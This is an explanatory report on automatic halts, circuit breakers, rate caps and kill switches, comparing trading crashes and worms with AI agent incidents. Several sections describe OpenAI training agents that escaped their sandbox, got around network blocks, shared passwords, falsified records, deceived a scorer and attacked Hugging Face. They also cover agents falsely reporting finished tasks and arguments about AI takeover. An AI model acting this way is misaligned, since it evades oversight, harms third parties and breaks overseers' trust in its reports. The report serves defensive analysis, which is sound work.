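The band blocks absurd prices immediately. In 2010 it would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture shares for a cent. The pause accommodates what the SEC, in its 2019 order, called "more fundamental price moves", in which the share may really be worth less. Because the pause applies on every exchange, orders can't move to one that is still open, as they did in 2010.

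Staff at the listing exchange may also declare a pause if trading looks abnormal when the best buying price has dropped below the band but sellers' prices remain inside it.

The rule misses gradual falls because the reference price falls with the market. If a share falls by 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average stays only about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching the 5 per cent band.

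This explains why the simulated pause never started in Wang and Saxena's runs with a fake headline. It also never started in 1,500 further runs that used real hoaxes, including a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In their sharper crash, it started about twice per run and limited the fall with 400 agents to 12.9 per cent instead of 17.3, removing a little over half of the damage the agents had added.

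### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

The American rule worked badly on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. Before the market opened, the S&P 500 fund SPY was already more than 5 per cent below Friday's close, and the E-Mini had fallen to its own 5 per cent limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

The New York Stock Exchange's safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the open. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* links this to the rapid fall in fund prices that set off the pauses. Arbitrageurs cannot safely keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds when they can't trade many of those shares or see current prices for them. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some funds had traded at sharp discounts to the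 value of their holdings, as Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported.

Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three each. If buyers were still missing when a fund came out of a pause, its price could soon reach the next band. The bands limit rises as well as falls, so a fund recovering from an absurdly low price could also trigger a pause.

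The late openings can't be the whole explanation. All Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time, yet a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile. 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pause.

A large, real price movement triggered each pause, so none was a false alarm in the usual sense. The trouble came from stopping one part of a connected system while another kept running. Companies that link AI agents face the same danger. If a company halts the agent that supplies prices but leaves the purchasing agents running, the purchasing agents may keep using old prices.

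### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 per cent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7 per cent, the market closed for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

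The limits gave investors a reason to sell quickly. Once the index had fallen 5 per cent, investors who wanted to sell that day knew that a further 2 per cent fall would stop trading until the next morning. It therefore made sense to sell as soon as trading resumed, and those sales pushed the index towards the second limit. The regulator itself called this a "magnet effect". On 7 January the index took about 13 minutes of trading to fall the first 5 per cent, and only a minute or two to fall the last 2 per cent.

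Two days are weak evidence, and investors had other reasons to sell. Chinese shares continued to fall later that month without the circuit breaker, so it did not cause the whole decline. But the gap between the limits seems to have been too small. American exchanges also halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and they close it for the day at 20 per cent. In March 2020 the index reached the first limit on four days but never reached the second.

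A longer halt also gives investors more reason to sell before it starts. An investor who fails to sell before a five-minute pause loses little by waiting, but the risk of having to wait overnight is a strong reason to sell first. AI agents could sell ahead of a known limit sooner than people, and many copies of one model would probably do so at the same time.

### Making markets slower

An exchange can also reduce the advantage of speed without halting trading, as Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, a firm that has offered to sell at the old price races to cancel its offer before other firms can buy. If ten equally fast firms race, including the seller, the seller cancels in time only one time in ten.

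"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" measures competition on speed using the small price gaps between the E-Mini and SPY, a future and a fund that both track the S&P 500. As firms spent heavily to become faster, the length of a typical gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

Their remedy is to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at the single price that balances supply and demand. If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, its advantage matters only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds, which is a thousandth of a tenth-of-a-second interval. If several firms want the same underpriced shares, the highest bidder gets them.

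The American exchange IEX instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. This gives its computers time to update prices before a fast trader can exploit old ones.

Neither measure gives a person time to step in. A tenth of a second is less than half the time a person takes to press a button when a light comes on. The two measures would also do little about selling that doesn't depend on being first. The fund that sold 75,000 contracts on 6 May 2010 took 20 minutes to sell them, and Wang and Saxena's agents made a decision once every four minutes. A useful delay for AI agents would have to last minutes or hours.

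### Tiered halts for groups of agents

AI agents outside finance have no share price to monitor, so another signal is needed. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider future marketplaces, separated from the open internet, where agents hire one another. They suggest measuring how often agents deal with one another, how much computing power one group uses and how quickly agents create new tools.

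The response would come in tiers. If agents in such a marketplace normally make 1,000 deals a minute and the number jumps to 5,000, the operator's software could first raise the fee for each deal, then limit the fastest agents, and finally pause everything that isn't essential. Full activity would resume after somebody had worked out what the anomaly was and, if necessary, contained it.

An automatic halt is attractive mainly because it stops the system before people have worked out what is wrong. They still need time to understand the problem, but during that time the system is idle instead of doing more damage. With an automatic halt, Knight's staff could have spent just as long looking for the fault, but with the router off.

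A halt set off by a false alarm therefore lasts until someone has investigated it, unless it ends automatically. Wang and Saxena tested a ten-minute freeze that began when the price fell unusually sharply within one minute. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations of normal price movement cut false alarms from 0.6 to 0.2 an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents, and from 2.4 to 1.5 an hour for 400 Google agents. With the higher threshold and a separate cap on losses, crashes were still at most 1.5 percentage points deeper than in a market without agents.

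The simulation also covered a case in which the bad news was true and the share was worth 8 per cent less. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their owners lost more than they would have by keeping their shares. With the freeze and the loss cap, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value. The halt helped the simulated investors, even though somebody might have called it a false alarm.

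A high rate of activity is a poor signal when agents do harm slowly. The recorded actions against Hugging Face, one every 11 seconds on the busiest day, would hardly stand out on a large website. The message board inside OpenAI would have been easier to detect, because the agents there had no need to contact one another for their tests but were soon posting hundreds of messages an hour. An alarm based on interactions between agents should work best where the normal number is close to zero.

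### Compulsory delays and secret limits

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines agents that belong to different organisations. In one example, many people use agents to find the cheapest insurance or electricity. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all switch to another supplier. None of the agents has made a mistake, and each company can see only part of the pattern.

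One proposal is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. A delay of the same length for everyone might only postpone the rush. If a thousand agents decide at noon to leave a supplier and each must wait an hour, a thousand customers leave at one o'clock. But the supplier gets an hour's warning, and customers have a chance to cancel.

Spreading the decisions out should work better, but only up to a certain number of agents. When Wang and Saxena gave each of 400 agents its own interval of between one and ten minutes, instead of four minutes for all, the fake headline crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs rather than in every run. With 600 agents, it crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs.

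Reid and colleagues also want software to monitor agents across a whole marketplace and to slow or pause them when too many do the same thing. The companies involved would have to share data about their agents. They argue that a related system to protect shared resources, such as computing credits, must keep its triggers secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold the details of monitoring from agents.

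Keeping the limit secret would weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before a limit they don't know about. But secrecy would also make halts harder for honest businesses to plan for, and agents may try to find the limit by experiment, as OpenAI's agents did with the scorer.

All these measures need someone with authority over every participant. A company that slows its own agents may lose business to competitors that don't, so Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail when agents compete for a shared resource. A marketplace can require a delay in its terms, but they point out that no central body can order every agent on the open internet to stop.

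### Caps and permissions

A company can limit its own agents without anyone else's agreement. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how many actions an agent takes, how often it uses each tool and how much computing power it uses, though they admit that choosing these limits is difficult.

In the earlier example, a thousand runaway agents deleted 100,000 customer accounts in about 17 minutes. If the company had limited each agent to ten deletions an hour, the agents could have deleted no more than 10,000 accounts in the first hour, and stopping them after 30 minutes would have saved at least 90,000. But with a limit on each agent, the total still grows with the number of agents. A single limit of 100 deletions an hour for the whole database would cap the total regardless of the number of agents, so it makes sense to limit actions on the protected resource as well as by each agent.

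Limits on computing end a run even if nobody has noticed a problem. This can help by accident. During the attack on Hugging Face, many runs ended together for unrelated reasons, which may have helped. But an agent that can see its budget running out has less to lose, so it may take greater risks, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent harm altogether by blocking an action before it happens, as a narrower token would have done at PocketOS. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and that the marketplace give it only the tools and data for that role.

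The system has to check an agent's permissions at the moment of each action. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during several days of negotiation, but the agent, which checked the limit only at the start, agrees to a price above $10,000. A fresh check before the agreement would have stopped the deal. A clearance period would have let the company cancel the deal before it took effect.

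| Measure | Signal it needs | Who can trigger it | Cost of a false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit up-limit down | recent prices of one share | the band is automatic; the listing exchange declares the pause | usually five or ten minutes without trading in that share | gradual falls; trouble in linked markets |
| Market-wide halt | a share index | the exchanges, automatically | all investors locked out, perhaps for the day | a crash in only a few shares |
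| Batch auction or very short delay | none | the exchange, which applies it all the time | no false alarms, but every order waits | harm that doesn't depend on being first |
| Tiered halt for agents | the rate of deals, messages or new tools | the marketplace's operator or its software | idle agents until somebody explains the alarm | slow harm; agents elsewhere |
| Clearance period | notice of each pending action | the person or company the agent acts for | a good deal cancelled | anything nobody checks in time |
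| Cap on actions or computing | a running total | the agent's operator, automatically | unfinished work | one harmful action within the cap |
| Permission | the action requested and the agent's current rights | the system that holds the data or money | one refused request | misuse of rights the agent does have |
| Kill switch | a person or program that notices the problem | whoever the operator authorises | a service out of action | harm already done; copies running elsewhere |

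### What European law requires

An EU regulation, RTS 6, already requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, as Wang and Saxena note. Firms must also know which algorithm sent each order, which would have saved Knight's staff much of their search. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm also has to stop the algorithm from sending more. The American market access rule, which Knight broke, focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the market.

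The main provision for AI systems in general is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or essential services. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to spot anomalies, override a system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

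The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, the duties will not cover many agents. For example, a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act also requires much less of the company that uses a system than of its developer. The user must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions and suspend it if certain risks appear. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the user must implement the developer's oversight measures. A developer could therefore supply a legally compliant stop button to a customer with no alarm to signal when to press it. Wiener's 1959 objection applies to such a button. The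 EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models does not fill this gap, since it sets out no emergency stops for agents.

### Doubts about kill switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a stop button would be enough. An automatic switch needs a trigger, and designers can only write triggers for events they anticipate, but companies use agents partly to handle situations that nobody anticipated.

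This is a serious problem for triggers that describe a particular kind of failure, but less so for limits on totals, such as the capital limit that Knight lacked. Limits on money spent, records deleted or data sent out would stop an agent whatever had caused its behaviour. They would not stop an agent from sending one confidential file to the wrong person, because one file would barely change the total.

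A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works only if a safe earlier state exists and people can identify it. A company can restore a database from a backup, but it can't make a stranger forget an email they have read. The earlier state can also be unsafe, as it was when Knight Capital's staff rolled back its trading software in 2012.

Stopping an agent can cause damage too. If somebody stops an agent halfway through moving customers' records from one database to another, some records may be in both and others in neither. A "safe state" therefore has to be prepared in advance, for example by having the agent work on a copy until the task is complete. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close oversight is expensive and reduces the benefit of using an agent. Staff who know that a stop will do harm may also hesitate to order one, as Knight's did.

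An operator with many agents also has to find everything that needs stopping. An agent may have started other agents or passed work to another company's system, and those can continue after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to track every task an agent delegates, so that one command can stop them all. Without such a record, a shutdown can miss some copies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The researchers also want operators to have a safe way to restart the work after a false alarm, and they suggest giving some automated systems the authority to stop agents, since people may be too slow.

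## Where the trading and worm comparisons fail for AI agents

Most automatic stops come from markets and computer networks, where the fast systems were simpler than AI agents. How well such stops would work for agents depends on how much agents have in common with those systems.

| Case | Time until most of the harm was done | Time until people responded effectively | What ended it | Could people undo it? | Actors | Did they adapt? |
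|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | under 10 minutes | about an hour | few machines left to infect | mostly; it erased nothing | 75,000 copies of one program | no |
| Flash crash, 2010 | about 15 minutes | that evening | buyers returned, perhaps because of an automatic pause | the most extreme trades only | many firms' programs | hardly |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | Knight and the exchange cut off the orders | very little | one to eight servers | no |
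| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | 78 minutes | the firm withdrew the file | yes, over about ten days | 8.5 million computers | no |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | about 30 hours | the deletion was complete | apparently, with the provider's help | one agent | yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | about 13 hours | about 46 hours | most agents' runs ended, then Hugging Face locked out the rest | passwords yes, copied data no | about 700 agents | yes |
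| Dutch vulnerability institute (DIVD), 2026 | seconds for the first server | a day or less | barriers between systems, then staff | copied data no | probably one agent | yes |

The times are only roughly comparable. The Hugging Face times start from the agents' first command on its servers. The response took 23 days if counted from the alert OpenAI's staff received on 27 June.

### Misread warnings and accidental stops

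In several cases, people had a warning but did not understand or act on it. Slammer's victims had six months to install a fix, Knight's staff received 97 emails about the fault, and OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism of OpenAI.

There were signs before that alert. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open, so it tried to break out through the software store and failed. Later that month, about seven weeks before the July attack began, other agents found Hugging Face users' passwords on the internet and used them to get into those users' accounts, according to OpenAI. The company has found no connection between those events and the attack.

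People stopped the process at Knight, CrowdStrike and DIVD. In the other cases, the harm mostly ended without human intervention. Slammer ran short of targets, the E-Mini steadied after an automatic pause, and most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped for reasons nobody has explained. Organisations that use agents should therefore set limits that take effect even when nobody has understood the warning.

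### Agents try another way when blocked

Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as much as a short paragraph. Moore and colleagues found that its author made two mistakes in the code that chose addresses, so each copy kept cycling through a limited set. No copy could correct the mistakes. The copies also couldn't get past a filter, because they all used the same channel in the same way.

OpenAI's agents did change their methods. They had been leaving one another notes in files. After OpenAI repaired the software store in early July, they put their messages in folder names instead. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, and the agent found a way around them.

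This changes what a block achieves. Suppose defenders take a time b to block each route and agents take a time f to find the next one. Then

**share of time with access = b / (b + f)**

Slammer had only one route, so a single block worked permanently. At OpenAI, agents took about two days to get back onto the internet after the repair of 6 July, and OpenAI took another 12 days to stop them. The agents had a way out for about 86 per cent of those two weeks. If OpenAI had closed each route within an hour and the agents had needed 47 hours to find each new one, the share would have been about 2 per cent. The agents might have needed less than 47 hours, since the tests were paused for part of that time.

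Some blocks worked. One agent took a temporary password from a Hugging Face server and tried to use it more widely, but the password's permissions did not allow it. After 20 July, OpenAI stopped closing routes one at a time. At first it refused all outgoing connections from its research environment, and later it removed the store from that environment altogether. If a system forbids everything that isn't on a short list, nobody has to guess an agent's next method. OpenAI had avoided such a strict rule because some of its research needed internet access or software from the store.

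Like agents, people can adapt. Chinese investors learned within days to sell ahead of the 2016 circuit breaker, which was a published rule. But the programs in the older cases kept following their instructions until somebody changed them.

### Many systems and no single operator

The E-Mini's automatic pause depended on the price of one contract, and Slammer could attack only one family of database software. An agent with a browser, a command line and a few passwords can move between services that have little in common, so no single measurement will reveal everything it might do wrong.

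On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They also stored files in someone else's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Each company could see only part of what was happening. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately until 20 July, when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software store.

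Reid and colleagues, in a 2026 report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warn of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The Hugging Face attack is only a partial example because OpenAI ran every agent and could have stopped them all once it knew. Markets also have failures that one organisation's controls can't reach. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble while other exchanges carried on.

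### Copies that work together

OpenAI's agents shared passwords, methods and work, whereas the trading programs of 2010 affected one another only through orders and prices, and Slammer's copies only interfered with one another. Wijk and colleagues estimated that, at the height of the attack, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the agents' main board related to it.

Unsafe practices can spread between agents in the same way. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes trying to mislead them. The eleven cases they described included agents passing unsafe practices on to other agents. The study was a small, deliberate search for failures, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

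Defenders can also exploit cooperation, because the agents need somewhere to communicate. OpenAI could close the parts of the store where they left messages, whereas a worm whose copies never communicate has no such channel to close. Still, cooperation and the ability to change methods are the best-supported differences from earlier fast systems. Having many separate operators was already a problem in markets.

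### Harm that nobody can cancel

Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 2010, but nobody has similar authority to undo the copying of a file. One of OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Another took a smaller private archive, encrypted it and put it in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The company could replace its passwords, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists that among the measures that worked. But the company could not be sure of retrieving every copy of the data.

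Stolen data is just as hard to recover when humans take it, so the permanence comes from the kind of harm and not from AI. If an agent only traded shares, an exchange could cancel its trades, although the exchanges chose not to cancel most of Knight's trades. Before giving an agent access to a system, a company can ask whether it could reverse the agent's actions there, and set the strictest limits where it could not.

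### Where agents are easier to handle

Agents are slow enough for a program to check each action before it takes effect. The actions that Hugging Face recovered span nearly 108 hours, according to Schneier. That is an average of one every 22 seconds for the whole group of agents. In 22 seconds, a single machine infected with Slammer could try 88,000 addresses. If an agent acts every ten seconds, a check that takes one second slows it by 10 per cent. Checking Knight's trades the same way, one at a time, would have slowed its router from nearly 1,500 trades a second to one.

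But an agent can write and start an ordinary program that runs as fast as the computer allows. At Hugging Face, the agents installed a small program on servers they had taken over, and it fetched new commands every five seconds without waiting for a model's output. A check on an agent's actions therefore has to cover what its programs may do after they start. The check also has to judge commands well, because one approved command can do all the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

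Agents also leave unusually readable records. In 2010, regulators had to infer trading firms' motives from orders and interviews, but OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasoning in words. Hugging Face used logs the agents left behind to group the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters.

These records are useful but not fully reliable, since agents falsified parts of some. Wijk and colleagues reported that every falsified part they saw was a simple test that a reader could easily spot, and that they saw no agent change the original records. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An organisation should therefore keep its own log somewhere its agents cannot write to, and somebody has to read it in time. The agents' messages sat in OpenAI's own store for two months, and an OpenAI team had seen some of them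 in May.

Agents also depend on computing power that somebody supplies. Slammer used its victims' computers, so each new infection added to its capacity. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but according to the published accounts, the models generating those commands ran on OpenAI's computers. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and moved the stored copies to restricted storage. Slammer had no central supplier, so nobody could have stopped it this way.

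This advantage disappears when attackers run the model themselves. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes Villager, a tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attacks. Attackers still have to pay for computers, which limits how many agents they can run, but no AI company can switch those agents off.

Finally, defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face wrote that it detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". Administrators fighting the Slammer worm in 2003 had no comparable help, and a copy of the worm was useful to them only for writing a filter against it. However, commercial models refused to examine Hugging Face's attack records, and attackers who use open models don't face such refusals. A company that expects to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand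 that its chosen model will examine attack records.

### The flash crash as a forecast

Writers often use the 2010 flash crash to explain what AI agents might do, and some overstate it. The trading programs followed fixed rules and most prices recovered within half an hour, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites the crash as a case of interaction between AI systems with catastrophic results. IT Brew (2025), a technology news site, reports a fall of about 9 per cent in about ten minutes. That figure includes losses from earlier in the day, and the sudden fall was 5 or 6 per cent.

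*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) uses the comparison most vividly. It appeared on Schneier on Security, the website of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, but he may not have written it, since it discusses his book in the third person. It opens with an openly fictional disaster in July 2028, in which millions of agents each do what their owners intended and together cause hundreds of deaths.

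| Step in the story | Closest real case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A minor fault at a shared supplier disrupts many companies | CrowdStrike's faulty file | strong |
| Many companies' agents respond by moving to other cloud providers at once | simulated trading agents that all sold on a fake headline | moderate, and only from simulations |
| The providers' agents mistake the rush for an attack and restrict service, which spreads the trouble | trading firms whose automatic pauses removed buyers in 2010 | strong for markets |
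| Extra demand for electricity leads utilities' agents to order blackouts, and driverless cars block the roads | none | none |
| Small investors' agents trade on the disorder until all markets have to close | the flash crash | partial; a five-second pause was followed by a recovery |

The cases support the early steps much better than the later ones. Slammer disrupted airlines, cash machines and an emergency call centre by overloading networks and computers they depended on. None of the cases includes an automated decision in one industry that set off automated decisions in another, and then in a third. The flash crash came closest when it spread from futures to shares, but arbitrage already linked those two markets closely.

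The article acknowledges that experts could dispute its details and bases its argument on the variety of agents that people may soon use. That makes the argument harder to test, since no particular failure would count against it. The article also usefully notes that most published advice covers attacks on one organisation because companies will pay for protection against those, while nobody profits directly from preventing an economy-wide failure.

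Two of its proposals would help with problems seen in the cases. Developers could test how different companies' models interact, then publish the results. This might reveal shared habits, such as selling on an unsourced headline. Agents could also carry a universal identity, as computers have internet addresses. Hugging Face might then have traced its intruders to OpenAI sooner, provided the agents could not hide or forge their identities. Those agents posted under one another's names on the message board, and a criminal would have good reason to do the same.

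*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three appeared among OpenAI's agents, which duplicated one another's work, overrode one another's requests to wait and worked together to deceive the scorer. A group of agents can therefore be both badly organised and dangerous.

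Chin uses the flash crash more cautiously, as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which many small disruptions weaken a society until one event sets off a catastrophe. Chin points out that trading firms took years to adopt fast programs but the market fell in minutes, so a slow change can lead to a sudden failure. The cases support at least that point, since Knight kept its forgotten function for nine years before it cost the firm $460 million in a morning.

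In Chin's pathway to disaster, AI replaces workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to live, and people gradually lose their autonomy. This pathway does not involve a crash, and the flash crash is no evidence for it. Chin acknowledges that no one died or lost autonomy because of the flash crash, and exchanges gained control afterwards by adding price limits for individual shares. The cases better support a weaker claim, that people become less able to take over from machines. Traders who went back to trading by hand in 2010 could follow only a few shares, and the software company that doubled its output let nearly a third of its changes through without human review.

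The Hugging Face attack also combines features of two of Chin's categories. He describes cyberattacks as intentional acts involving a single agent, and treats unintended harm from many agents as gradual loss of control. At Hugging Face, 700 agents carried out a cyberattack that no person intended. A company that assigned the two risks to separate teams could easily have missed it.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain cites the crash in an interview with Lawfare to argue for controlling AI agents early. He fears that it is at first too early to tell what rules a technology needs, and then too late to impose them. The history of trading halts only partly supports him. The E-Mini's pause helps his case because the exchange had built it before it was needed. But American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares only after the crash, and they could still do so because regulators had authority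 over all of them. No one has comparable authority over agents on the open internet, which is a better reason to act early than the crash itself.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These events are among the best documented, but they are not typical, so they show what can happen and not how often. Regulators could reconstruct the flash crash because exchanges keep records of every order. The Hugging Face attack is well known partly because the victim published an account before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A similar incident that stayed inside one company might never have become public.

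To calculate a rate, we would also need to count the times when nothing went wrong. The fund behind the 2010 sale had sold as many contracts within the previous year without a crash, though by a different method. With AI agents, even the failures are hard to count. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. A company that ran 100 large tests without an escape would not have shown that escapes are rare, because it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of that result even if 3 per cent of such tests led to an escape.

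The way these cases were selected probably also distorts the comparison. Investigators find noisy attackers more easily than quiet ones, so agents may look clumsier in these cases than they are. After a severe accident, people also search old records for warnings and usually find some. To judge OpenAI's decision of 27 June fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed.

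## Whether speed and numbers make a new kind of risk

The boldest claims that speed and numbers create a new kind of risk are about future AI that could match people at nearly all mental work. None of the systems in the cases so far could do that, so these claims rest more on reasoning and arithmetic than on incidents.

### A mind that only runs faster

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a human brain copied into a computer and run at a million times its natural speed. It could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. He called this a speed superintelligence. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence* defines the term as a system that does what an ordinary human mind can do, only much faster. Such a mind might never have an idea that was beyond a person. But nobody could supervise it by following its reasoning, because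 it would do almost two years of thinking while a supervisor paused for a minute.

How much this would change depends on what else takes time. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, suggested that human brain power is the main thing limiting the pace of civilisation. If so, faster thinking would speed up almost everything. A simple formula shows what happens when something else sets the pace:

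**t = W + C/s**

The length of a project is t = W + C/s, where W is the time spent waiting for the outside world, C is the thinking time at human speed and s is the speed-up. If a laboratory project needs 100 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for cells to grow, a mind 100 times as fast would finish in 101 days instead of 200, and one a million times as fast would save only about one more day. But a computer break-in that needs 20 hours of thinking and ten minutes of waiting would take 22 minutes at the hundredfold speed-up. Faster thinking is therefore most dangerous when the whole task happens inside computers.

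The computer scientist Yorick Wilks argued in *Danger Ahead With AI* (2019), a lecture that criticised Bostrom, that enough parallel hardware can always supply more speed, so it is hard to connect speed with any advance in intelligence. This is a good reason not to call a faster program more intelligent, but a fast program can do damage without any intelligence, as the Slammer worm did.

Parallel hardware also can't shorten every task. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who thought ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. A thousand agents can delete accounts a thousand times as fast as one, because each deletion is separate. They gain much less when each step depends on the one before.

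### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could overwhelm people without thinking any faster or better than they do, if there were enough of it. His argument rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run:

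**10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years**

The computing used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If training had taken a year, the same hardware could run all these copies at once. With four times the hardware, the developer could have finished training in three months and could then run almost 1.3 billion copies at a time.

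Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. Both are very uncertain, and an error in either changes the estimated number of copies by the same factor. If each copy took 100 times as much computing to run, there would be three million copies. If training took a thousandth as much computing, there would be 300,000. The calculation also leaves out memory, which can limit how many copies a computer runs. But even 300,000 is ten times the number of agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, so the claim that copies could be extremely numerous holds even if the inputs are far off.

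Karnofsky's claim that AI copies could defeat humanity depends on more than their numbers. He asks readers to suppose that the copies coordinate to overthrow people, and leaves the reasons they might do so for later essays. He therefore gives no reason to expect a large population of copies to be hostile, only an account of what they could do if they were.

He also considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He accepts that this would make a takeover harder but expects the copies to find somewhere safe to run, perhaps by persuading people to rent servers for them or by faking records of ordinary work. The behavior of OpenAI's agents modestly supports this, since they falsified parts of their records and created administrator accounts. But the models behind the agents apparently ran only on OpenAI's computers, where the company could stop them.

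Copies may also work together better than the same number of people. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog post critical of Bostrom, points out that people can think much more than they can communicate, while computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. But fast communication did not give OpenAI's group of agents a common plan. One agent passed on its notes in a single file, and the group still duplicated work.

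### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. He predicts that computing clusters will be large enough by then to run millions of instances, according to Fortune (2026).

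At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking as 500 million working at the ordinary pace, provided they could divide up the work. But the essay is inconsistent about speed. It first describes AI as hundreds of times faster than people, then says the geniuses could take ten mental actions for each of ours. If a supervisor takes an hour to respond, the agents would do ten hours of human work at the lower speed and at least 200 hours at the higher one.

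Amodei thinks the danger depends mostly on what the country would choose to do. He considers it plausible that some systems will be capable, persistent and badly behaved at once, though he rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power.

Amodei argues that AI systems could all fail in the same way, because AI companies use similar training methods and may build on a few base models. He is replying to people who expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, as people do. This is his best argument that numbers matter, because more copies of a model do not add independent judgement. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, and investigators found none that tried to report the others.

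In his earlier essay, Amodei explains why even such a country could not do everything at once. Cells take days to grow, trials on people can take years, and some discoveries have to come before others. He guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one. One commenter in the forum thread *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be sure there was no way round these delays, when AI would put more thought into the problem than civilisation ever has. That is a fair objection to treating the delays as fixed, but Amodei also expects AI to shorten them over time. He and the commenter disagree about how soon that will happen, and both are guessing.

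### War without a referee

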